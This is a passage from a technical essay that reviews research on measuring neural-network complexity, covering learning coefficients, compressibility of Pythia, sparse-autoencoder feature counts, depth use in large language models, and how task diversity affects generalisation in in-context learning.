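Exact local learning coefficients are hard to derive for larger networks, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) proves upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. For example, suppose a network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, but its training data need only 20 hidden neurons. Each needed neuron has 11 weights and adds 5.5 to the bound. Each spare neuron adds only 0.5, because once its output weight is zero, its ten input weights can take any value. The bound is therefore 20 × 5.5 + 80 × 0.5 = 150, compared with 550 for half the network's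 1,100 weights. With 200 hidden neurons, half the number of weights rises to 1,100, but the bound rises only to 200.

So the LLC can stay low in a very large network if fitting the data doesn't require most of its neurons. But to predict the LLC from this bound, an auditor would have to know how many neurons are required.

### Compressing the Pythia models

The LLC should also limit how far someone can compress a network. Suppose we round each of $d$ weights to a grid with spacing $h$. The rounded weights represent a cell of volume about $h^d$, and the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ if the whole cell fits inside the allowed region. Setting $h^d$ equal to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ and counting one bit for each halving of $h$ gives

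$$\text{bits per weight} \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon .$$

This argument is informal, because a cell can have the right volume and still not fit. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) therefore also proves a related theorem. Under certain assumptions, there is a code for $n$ data points in which the length of the model's description grows as $\lambda \ln n$.

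They then tested the relationship on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights of checkpoints from different stages of training more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a linear fit on the estimated LLC explained at least 98% of the variation in the number of rounding levels. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but less regular pattern.

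This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both quantities rise during training. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of rounding levels against the training step instead of the LLC, the curves looked similar. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than training time does. A stronger test would compare models with the same training time but different LLCs.

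### Estimating the volume

Nobody can compute $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for a network with billions of weights. Researchers instead move the weights randomly near $w^*$, favoring low loss, and measure how much the average loss rises. If $T$ is the strength of the random motion, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds $T/2$ to the average. Dividing the total increase by $T$ therefore gives $d/2$ for an ordinary minimum and less when some directions are flat.

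Urdshals and colleagues note that this method's theoretical guarantees rest on conditions that don't hold for all neural networks, and that the result depends on $T$, although in principle it shouldn't. The only theoretically recommended value of $T$ made the estimates unstable. Their estimates were in the hundreds for the Pythia models, which have millions to billions of parameters, and they call these values unrealistic. They consider the estimates useful for comparing checkpoints of one model under the same settings. The size view requires comparing models of different sizes, where the estimates are less reliable.

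We can also measure the volume itself at a fixed tolerance. The exponent $\lambda$ leaves out the constant $c$, so a steep bowl and a shallow one have the same LLC even though far fewer weight settings fall within the tolerance in the steep one. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that random starting weights have a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of giving nearly the same predictions as the trained Pythia-31M.

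Taking the logarithm of this probability gives a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight. Storing a weight normally takes only 16 or 32 bits, so this is probably a large overestimate. The method tends to underestimate the volume, which inflates the description length. Scherlis and Belrose still found that the description length increased during language model training and was larger for networks that had overfitted their training data.

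The network that memorises random answers for 10,000 names shows why volume is related to description length. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible lists of answers, and each setting of the weights gives only one list. The average list therefore gets at most $2^{-10{,}000}$ of all possible settings, which corresponds to 10,000 bits.

### How deep a feature lies

Volume and dimension describe a whole network or layer. In 2024, Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, proposed a measure for a single feature. They fit linear probes for the feature after successive blocks of layers and score how much each probe learns from the activations. If $I_\ell$ is the score after block $\ell$ of $n$, the feature's complexity is

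$$K = 1 - \frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell .$$

Suppose that in a four-block network, the scores for a colour are 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, and the scores for whiskers are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The colour has a complexity of 0.075 and the whiskers 0.75.

They applied this to 10,000 features from near the end of ResNet50, an image classifier. The features came from a dictionary, so the method still requires finding features first, but it can score any feature without a complete list. Colours, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks were among the simplest features. Features related to people were in the middle, although the classifier has no category for people. Whiskers and insect legs were the most complex.

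Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. Simple features also tended to reach the end of the network through its residual connections, which carry early results past later layers. Complex features tended to matter less for the classifier's decisions.

During training, the important features became readable in earlier layers. The inputs and the architecture therefore don't determine a feature's complexity on this measure, which can fall as the network learns a shorter way to compute the feature.

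Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, which depends on linear probes, can overestimate a feature's complexity when a layer contains the feature in a form that a linear probe can't easily recover. This would happen with the two rare, opposed features in one neuron, which a ReLU recovers much better than any linear probe.

The score also depends on the network's depth. A feature that is unreadable before the fifth block and perfectly readable from then on has a complexity of 0.4 in a network with ten blocks but 0.08 in one with fifty, even though both networks needed five blocks to compute it. To compare networks of different depths, researchers would have to count the blocks needed to compute a feature instead of averaging the score across all blocks.

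### The same networks on different measures

Principal components and intrinsic dimension are closest to the number of occupied dimensions, the LLC to description length, and decodability to the number of sequential steps. None of them gives the number of features, the remaining sense of complexity introduced at the start.

The measures can disagree about which of two networks is more complex. In the example below, the first network folds an interval in half fifty times. The second has one neuron for each of 10,000 equally common names. Each name has one trainable weight, which gives the yes-or-no answer for that name as 1 or 0. The second network's loss is the squared error.

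| Measure | Fifty folds | 10,000 memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components for 95% of the variance | 1 | 9,500 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | undefined |
| Local learning coefficient | grows with each fold | 5,000 |
| Decodability-based complexity of the output | 0.98 | 0 |

The folding network is about as complex as possible when measured by decodability, because no linear probe can predict whether the final output will be above or below ½ until the last fold. Memorisation is simpler by this measure, because a probe can read the answer as soon as the network has recognised the name. Measuring by principal components reverses the order. The nearest-neighbour estimate fails for the names because they are all equally far apart. The ratios of distances are then all 1, so their logarithms are zero and the formula divides by zero.

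The LLC is 5,000 because each of the 10,000 weights has to be right, and it would still be 5,000 if every answer were yes. A short program could produce that list of answers, just as one could repeat a single fold fifty times. The LLC measures how precisely the weights of a given architecture must be set, so it can be large even when the function has a very short description.

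## Do larger and deeper networks compute more complex features?

A larger language model could be more complex internally because it has more features, or because its features take more steps to compute. Measurements of trained models suggest that the number of features rises with model size, though perhaps more slowly than published figures indicate. There is much less evidence that deeper models use more sequential steps in their computations.

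### Feature counts from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on four language models of different sizes. For each token, their method finds the layer whose activations matter most for predicting the next token, then trains a single autoencoder on the selected activations. They counted a latent as an interpretable feature if its value exceeded 15 and it was active in at least four contexts. The count rose from 433 in the smallest model to 14,022 in the largest, and they concluded that larger models contain more features.

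However, several settings changed along with the model:

| Model | Width | Dictionary size | Active latents per token | Latents counted | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The dictionary always had eight latents per dimension, so the count for the smallest model couldn't have exceeded 7,168. The count rose by a factor of 32 between the smallest and largest models. The larger dictionary accounts for a factor of 4.6, and the remaining factor of 7 comes from an increase in the share of latents that met the criterion.

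The criterion may favour wide models. Zeng and colleagues rescale each activation vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This gives a vector of width $n$ a length of $\sqrt n$, which is about 30 for the smallest model and 64 for the largest. Each latent's direction has length 1, so a latent with a value of 15 contributes a vector half as long as the whole activation vector in the smallest model, but less than a quarter as long in the largest. If the active directions are at right angles, their squared values can add up to about $n$ at most, so no more than three latents could exceed 15 at once in the smallest model, compared with 18 in the largest. The researchers apparently used the same threshold for all four models, since the only settings they list as adapted to each model are the range of layers and the number of active latents.

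The size of this bias depends on how evenly the vector's length is spread across the active latents. If it were spread equally, each active latent would have a value between 5 and 6 in every model, and the threshold would affect all four models in the same way. Some latents reach 15, so the values must be uneven. This makes some bias likely, but the published counts don't show how much.

The number of active latents also rises with model size, but only in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The average latent is active for about 0.4% of tokens in each model, so latents in the larger models don't have more chances to meet the criterion.

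The two Llama models make a fairer comparison, because they belong to the same family and differ less in width. The count rises 2.6-fold between them, while the dictionary doubles in size. A better test would use the same dictionary size for every model and set the threshold in proportion to the length of the activation vector.

The number of features found also depends on the method. Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK autoencoder on each of the 16 layers of the 1-billion-parameter Llama, with the same dictionary size as before. These autoencoders found between 2,675 and 3,135 latents per layer, little more than half of the 5,319 that the main method found in the same model. The count didn't grow with depth and was lowest in the last layer. So the results fit the idea that larger models have more features, but an auditor can't use them to predict how many more.

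### Intrinsic dimension stays near 20

Another measure, the intrinsic dimension of a network's activations, hardly changes with network size. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated it for six models on Wikipedia text, using distances to the two nearest neighbours. The models came from three families and were between 768 and 2,048 dimensions wide. In all six, the estimate peaked in the middle layers, at 19.2 to 22.1. The larger model in each family had a higher peak than the smaller one, but by at most 1.4, even though it was more than twice as wide. An estimator that uses more neighbours gave peaks of 23 to 30, with differences of about 3 to 4 within each family.

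This is consistent with the rising feature counts, because intrinsic dimension depends on how many features vary independently among similar inputs, not on how many a model has in total. An intrinsic dimension of 20 is also consistent with 128 active latents per token, because a group of latents that always rise and fall together adds only one dimension.

The agreement between the six models resembles the earlier result for transformers trained on artificial processes. But Mabrok had only about 1,800 activation vectors per layer. In 20 dimensions, a grid with only two points along each direction has about a million points. Neighbours in such a small sample are far apart, so the estimate could miss directions in which the activations vary only slightly. A wider model might have more such directions.

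The six models also have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and none is among the four models used for the feature counts. Measuring both quantities in the same models would show directly whether one rises while the other stays level.

### What additional width improves

A wider model usually predicts text better, but it doesn't necessarily represent more features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* distinguishes two ways width can reduce a model's loss (its average prediction error). In weak superposition, the network leaves out many features, and the loss is roughly the total frequency of those features. Extra width helps by making room for more of them. In strong superposition, the network represents nearly every feature, and the paper attributes the remaining loss to other sources of error, such as interference.

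We can estimate how interference depends on width. Take two random directions of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, and turn the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them. The overlap is then one coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry

$$\text{average squared overlap} = \frac1n .$$

Doubling the width therefore halves the squared interference, even if the network gains no new features. In this case a larger model would read the same features more accurately.

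Language models roughly follow this pattern. Shi and colleagues report that the part of the loss that depends on width $n$ falls in proportion to $1/n^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Doubling the width would then cut that part by about 47%, close to the 50% expected from interference.

However, an exponent near 1 is consistent with both explanations. If a network in weak superposition stores the $n$ most common features, and the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, then the total frequency of the features it leaves out is also approximately proportional to $1/n$. Strong superposition is the simpler explanation because it gives an exponent near 1 without requiring such a particular set of frequencies, but we can't determine how many features a model has from its loss alone.

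A network's size more directly predicts how much it can memorise. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorising a random yes or no for each of 10,000 names would take roughly 2,800 parameters.

This figure also makes the counting argument about computing ANDs more realistic, lowering the limit for one weight matrix in a layer of width 4,096 from about 12 million ANDs to about 3 million. But the 3.6 bits measure capacity for arbitrary data. Ordinary text has patterns, and a model that learns a rule covering thousands of sentences needs far fewer bits than one that stores each of them. So the number of parameters limits how much a model can memorise, but we can't tell from it which features the model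 forms.

### What the later layers do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) provide the main evidence on depth in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They asked whether deeper models use their extra layers to build more complex features or just spread the same work over more layers. Most of their experiments used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten random school mathematics problems. They repeated the main experiments on other Llama and Qwen models.

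They first compared the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the residual stream. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. If every layer added an unrelated vector of the same length, the stream's length would grow with the square root of the number of layers, so a new contribution would be 22% as long as the stream after 20 layers and 13% after 60. That decline is too gradual to explain the sharp drop around the middle.

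The direction of the layers' contributions changed at about the same depth. Layers before the middle mostly added vectors that opposed what the residual stream already contained, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. Later layers mostly added vectors that pointed in the same direction as the stream, strengthening its existing contents.

These measurements don't show whether later layers use what earlier ones computed. To test this, the researchers ran a prompt once normally and once with a single layer skipped, then measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it affected the model's prediction about as strongly. Layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another.

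A transformer also passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a layer could compute something that only matters later in the text. The researchers tested this by skipping a layer for the first part of the text and measuring the effect on the rest. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top.

Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the second half does instead. This method applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the layers' influence fell. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the next token.

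### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. Let $e_\ell$ be the influence of layer $\ell$ on later computation. The score is the average layer number, weighted by influence:

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

A four-layer network with influences of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a score of 2. With the influences reversed, the score is 3.

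The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems, or with the number of facts a question required in sequence. The experiment used only 20 examples for each level, so it could have missed a small effect. Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to how many layers a problem needs. A hard problem may have a long written solution in which each token is easy to predict from the ones before it, so the model can use more tokens instead of more layers.

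Another experiment compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with a separately trained 14-billion-parameter one. For every pair of layers, one from each model, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicted the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through one model corresponded to a layer halfway through the other. If the larger model had done the same computation as the smaller one in its early layers and then computed something further, its last layers would have had no good match.

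This supports the idea that the deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers. But the test only shows which layer of the smaller model matches best, and even the best match can leave a lot unexplained. The larger model could have many new features at every depth and still produce the same diagonal pattern.

### Longer networks, the same proportions

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these experiments to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They located the change from building to refining in three ways. One was the layer where contributions switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it. The others used the logit lens, and looked for the layer where the difference from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, or where the five likeliest tokens start to overlap with the final five.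 For the base models on a test of everyday language understanding, the change came after these shares of the layers:

| Parameters | Layers | Contributions reinforce the stream | Difference halves | Likeliest tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 75% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69% | 95% | 97% |

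The share of layers before the change, measured by the direction of the contributions, is fairly stable, so the number of layers before the change grows from 17 in the smallest model to 44 in the largest. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers, and the change comes at the same place in both. An auditor using this measure could make a reasonable prediction of where the change occurs from the layer count alone.

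But the three measures give different estimates of what share of the layers comes after the change. In the largest model, it is about a third by the first measure and only 3% by the last. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the difference from the final prediction halved after 2 layers on school mathematics, but after 21 and 25 layers on the other two tests.

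Training a model to write out long chains of reasoning didn't make it use more layers per token. On contest mathematics, the layers' contributions in the 32-billion-parameter model changed direction after 47 layers both before and after this training. Hu and colleagues suggest that the trained models reason better because they write more, which gives them more passes through the same layers.

Task difficulty made little difference either. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, the change came after 44 layers for everyday language and 47 for both school and contest mathematics. As in the earlier experiments, these are averages over whole answers, which include many tokens that would be easy in any problem.

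### Depth still predicts performance

Deeper models tend to perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after they controlled for other factors related to scale. If the additional layers don't build more complex features, they must help in some other way.

Extra layers may reduce error by averaging. If $L$ layers each independently estimate the same quantity with error variance $\sigma^2$, the average of their estimates has variance $\sigma^2/L$. Doubling the depth then halves this variance without making any layer's computation more complex. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) compared this with other ways of using depth, including one where each layer builds more abstract features from those below. Based on how activations change from layer to layer, it concluded that language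 models use most of their layers in a way similar to averaging.

### Circuits that span several layers

One objection is that researchers have found circuits in which one layer clearly builds on another. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace, an early layer records at "Lovelace" that the previous word was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a later layer finds that record and predicts "Lovelace", which it couldn't do without the earlier step.

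Csordás and colleagues found signs of such circuits in their own data. They removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread any further. This had little effect for most pairs of layers, but in a few pairs the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one, including some pairs whose layers were far apart.

So language models do compose steps. This is consistent with the claim that later layers mostly refine the prediction, because a circuit of five or ten steps fits easily into the first half of an 80-layer model. To predict complexity from depth, we need to know whether the longest circuits grow longer when a model has more layers, and finding a circuit in one model can't show that. Ten prompts are also too few to rule out long circuits that are rarely active, even though the researchers recorded the largest effect over all prompts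 to avoid missing them.

### Why similar layers can still do different work

Low scores for depth use can also have a less interesting explanation. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) studied a score based on how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The similarity is 1 if the arrangements are identical except for rotation and scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. Their score is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. It ranges from 1, if all layers are alike, to the number of layers $L$, if all are unrelated. They call it effective depth, but it doesn't count the layers whose results later layers build on.

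Suppose that every layer adds something completely new, and that all these updates have the same size and spread. After $\ell$ layers, the stream is the sum of $\ell$ updates. After $m$ layers, it still contains those $\ell$ updates along with $m - \ell$ others, and the similarity works out as $\ell/m$. For a given $m$, the similarities with all earlier layers add up to $(m-1)/2$. Adding these up for every $m$, counting each pair in both orders and including the $L$ pairs of a layer with itself gives a total of $L(L+1)/2$. There are $L^2$ pairs, so the score is

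$$\frac{L^2}{L(L+1)/2} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This score is always below 2. A 32-layer network in which no layer repeats another would score only 1.94, because the residual stream retains the outputs of all earlier layers.

In 15 of the 16 language models that Gahtan and colleagues measured, the score was 20% to 44% below this reference value, mainly because the layers' updates resembled one another. The remaining model scored above the reference, but fell below it once the researchers gave every token's activations the same length. So layers repeat each other to some extent, but a score of 1.5 doesn't mean that a model uses only one or two of its layers.

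This is a good reason to distrust evidence based only on how little the residual stream changes between layers. It matters less for the layer-skipping experiments. A late layer may have little effect on later layers only because the stream already has a large norm, but the effect is still small, and later layers can't build on a layer's output without being affected by it.

### A more controlled test

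In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found more signs that models use extra layers for harder problems. They gave models short stories about family relationships. For example, given that John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories contained chains of 2 to 10 relationships, with 100 stories for each length. Because each answer was a single token, the models couldn't write out intermediate steps.

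The researchers used the logit lens to look for the layer where the right answer started to appear. In most of the smaller models, it appeared at the same depth for stories with short and long chains. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it appeared several layers earlier for stories with short chains.

They also traced how information moved through the models by changing one relationship in a story, restoring the original activations at a single layer and position, and checking whether the original answer returned. If it did, the activations at that point still carried the information that determined the answer. With longer chains, models generally started combining information from different parts of the story at earlier layers and used more layers to do it.

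Curth and colleagues describe this evidence for pretrained models as limited, and the tracing experiments used at most 30 stories per setting. The evidence is still compatible with the earlier null results, because a depth score averaged over all layers and a whole answer could easily miss a shift of a few layers on the one token that requires them. The result shows that some models use more of their existing layers for harder problems, but it doesn't show that adding layers leads to more complex features.

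### How training changes the use of depth

Curth and colleagues found clearer differences between easy and hard stories after they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. The effect was strongest when the training wasn't designed to preserve the models' general language abilities. Since the number of layers stayed the same, training must have changed how the models used them.

Csordás and colleagues saw something similar in small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics problems. These models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, and used more of their layers on the answer when they weren't also trained to predict the question. The researchers suggest that predicting the question takes up capacity because the question is unpredictable. For most examples, fine-tuning an existing Llama model didn't have this effect. The tests covered only a few examples, but they suggest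 that the usual task of predicting all of the text may partly explain how large models use their depth.

The architecture seems to contribute too. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if this noticeably hurt performance. A 12-layer model had 12 effective layers, while a 32-layer model had only 18, though it still performed better. As layers add to the residual stream, its variance grows, so later layers barely change it.

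The paper proposes sparsity as a remedy. One form of sparsity is the mixture of experts, an architecture that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, provide some support for this remedy. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that protein models underuse their later layers in much the same way as language models do, even when they don't learn by predicting the next token. This underuse increased less with model size in ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model.

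Finding the same pattern in proteins makes it less likely that the statistics of language are the cause. It also means that an auditor who knows what proportion of layers is effective in ordinary transformers shouldn't assume the same proportion in a mixture-of-experts model of equal depth.

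## Does more varied input produce richer features?

Testing the inputs view requires keeping the architecture fixed and changing the data. More varied data could make a network more complex, because there is more to represent, or simpler, because one general rule may be easier to learn than a long list of cases, and there is evidence for both.

### The diversity hypothesis

The diversity hypothesis, an early version of the inputs view, was proposed in 2020. It predicts that a network will form features people can interpret, at a given level of abstraction, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. The reasoning is that a network trained on data with little variety can rely on memorised details, which people can't interpret. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis didn't expect variety always to be enough, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

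The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. The game generates its levels at random. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters, they found features for the objects whose arrangement varies between levels, such as coins, saws and enemies. Features in the other layers were much harder to interpret.

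The agent used these features. When the researchers edited its weights to remove the saw feature, it hit a saw and failed in 12.8% of levels, up from 0.4%, while most other failures hardly changed. But when they left the weights unchanged and made the saws invisible, it failed this way in 32% of levels. The agent must have had other ways of detecting saws, so a list of its readable features would have been incomplete.

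They then trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number. Two of the researchers independently rated how interpretable eight features of each agent were, which gives four ratings per row:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable (range) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 10–21% | 14% |
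| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

The overall trend is clear, but the individual ratings are noisy. For one series of agents, the first rater's score fell from 53% at 100 levels to 11% at 1,000, then rose to 90% at 10,000. The second rater gave the same 100-level agent only 9%, so the dip probably comes from how hard the features were to judge.

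The researchers pointed out other weaknesses. The raters weren't told the number of levels but could sometimes guess it, because when an agent had memorised its levels, its predictions of its own success formed an unusually smooth curve. The raters also stopped once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

In one experiment, researchers retrained a CoinRun agent with randomly generated graphics, hoping that the added variety would produce readable visual features. A standard method for visualising features still showed nothing recognisable. The researchers suggested that variety only helps if the task depends on it, and an agent can play CoinRun, a simple video game, using simple visual shortcuts.

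### Readable features and complex features

A network can be interpretable without being complex. The agent trained on 100 levels attended to irrelevant background objects and seemed to have memorised how long each level takes. A network can contain a great many details like these, as did the one that memorised answers for 10,000 names. An agent with a few good object detectors could be both simpler and easier to interpret.

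The CoinRun experiment can't show whether varied training produces more features either, because the researchers rated eight features in every agent. It suggests that variety leads to a general solution, and that a general solution is made of learned, readable features. Later experiments have tested the first claim much more thoroughly than the second.

### A switch from memorising to a general method

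In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a version where the variety of tasks can be controlled exactly. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The transformer sees up to 16 inputs $x_k$ with targets $y_k = w\cdot x_k + \text{noise}$, and predicts each target from its input and the earlier pairs. Every training sequence takes its task from a fixed pool of $M$ tasks, but its inputs and noise are new. Raising $M$ therefore adds variety without adding data.

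The best possible predictor for these training sequences knows the pool. It checks how well each task fits the examples so far and averages the tasks accordingly:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}} .$$

Here $E_i$ is the sum of squared errors that task $i$ would make on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The name dMMSE stands for discrete minimum mean squared error. If $w$ could instead be any list of numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the best predictor would be ridge regression,

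$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far and $y$ contains their targets.

To see the difference with one number instead of eight, suppose the pool contains only the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the true slope is 0.5. The examples are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1)$. A slope of 1 has a total squared error of 1.25 and a slope of −1 has 11.25, so dMMSE gives nearly all the weight to 1 and estimates a slope of 1.00. Ridge regression estimates $2.5/5.25$, or 0.48.

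dMMSE would also require a network to store more than ridge regression would. For a pool of 32,768 tasks, dMMSE needs 262,144 numbers, none of which ridge regression needs. A more varied pool makes this memorising solution longer but doesn't change the general solution, ridge regression.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like dMMSE and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. To find where this change happened, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences per task. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, extra training eventually moved the transformer away from ridge regression. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training brought it closer.

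This result complicates predictions based on an ideal predictor. In the belief-state experiments, researchers correctly predicted what the network would represent by working out the best predictor for its training data. Here, dMMSE is the best predictor for any finite pool, but above the threshold the transformer learned ridge regression, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss.

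Limited memory doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If the transformer had simply stored the tasks imprecisely, it should have behaved like a blurred version of dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues built one with the best possible amount of blur, and the transformer still did better on new tasks.

The threshold also depended on the network and its training. A smaller transformer, with 4 layers instead of 8 and half the width, switched from memorising to generalising somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, while widening the larger one had no effect. Weight decay lowered the threshold. So for some pools of tasks, the data alone are not enough to predict whether a network will memorise or generalise, because the outcome can also depend on its size or training settings.

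Other work supports the switch but makes the threshold less clear. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) used a measure of variety other than the number of tasks and also found that transformers changed from a specialised solution to a more general one. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024) proved that a much simpler model, with one layer of linear attention, needs only a small number of tasks to learn linear regression in context. However, that model can't switch from memorising to generalising, because it can't express the memorising solution.

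### Generalising without learning features

The second step in the argument, from a general solution to learned features, looks much weaker after Turnbull and Simon's *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026). They studied the same regression task using kernel machines, which fit a weighted combination of fixed functions, and networks in the lazy regime, with a random first layer that never changes. Although the features of these models were fixed before training, they also learned to solve new tasks.

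Their explanation starts by writing the memorising solution as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies together some of the numbers in the input. Models with fixed features learn the terms with few factors first. The simplest one applies the average training task to the new input $x_{\text{new}}$. After that comes a term with three factors,

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_{\text{new}} .$$

Since $y_i$ is $w \cdot x_i$ plus noise, the average of $y_i x_i$ is proportional to $w$. The sum in brackets therefore points roughly towards the true task, whether or not that task was in the pool. Terms with more factors depend on finer details of the pool and pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. On this account, a model generalises because it hasn't fully learned these terms, which it needs to memorise the training tasks.

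The three-factor term only approximates ridge regression. With $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions and the scaling that Turnbull and Simon derive, it recovers on average a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the true task. This fraction is 64% for 16 examples in 8 dimensions and 96% for 96 examples in 3 dimensions.

This suggests that data can be varied without containing many tasks. For the three-factor term to work well, the pool of tasks only has to be centred on zero and spread equally in every direction. In three dimensions, four tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron are enough. Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on four such tasks, and it generalised almost perfectly and still hadn't started to memorise after a billion training sequences. A random pool needs more tasks partly because small random samples are lopsided.

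They then tested the idea on ordinary 12-layer transformers, which can learn features. Every pool had 256 tasks, centred and equally spread, but the pools differed in kurtosis, a statistic that depends on how often extreme values occur. Transformers trained on a normal random pool began memorising earliest. Those whose pool had its excess kurtosis cut to 30% began later, and those whose pool had none kept generalising throughout training. The normal pool was also less symmetric than the other two, so comparing the other two better isolates the effect of kurtosis. That comparison shows that the number of tasks isn't enough to predict which solution a network will learn, even when its architecture is fixed.

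Turnbull and Simon studied linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and they don't claim that their result extends to language. They also don't claim that transformers avoid learning features, since learning them certainly makes in-context learning more efficient. But they do show that a network with a frozen random layer can solve tasks it has never seen, so an auditor can't conclude from a model's success on new tasks that it has learned rich features, or any features at all. The CoinRun agents' success on unseen levels was useful evidence because the researchers also examined the agents' networks.

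### Counting regions for chat, mathematics and code

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offers a way to count features inside a network without choosing the size of the dictionary. The program reads activations one batch at a time, subtracts a common centre from each and scales it to length 1. An activation close enough to a stored example joins that example's region. Otherwise, it becomes a new stored example with its own region. The program stops when a whole batch produces no new regions.

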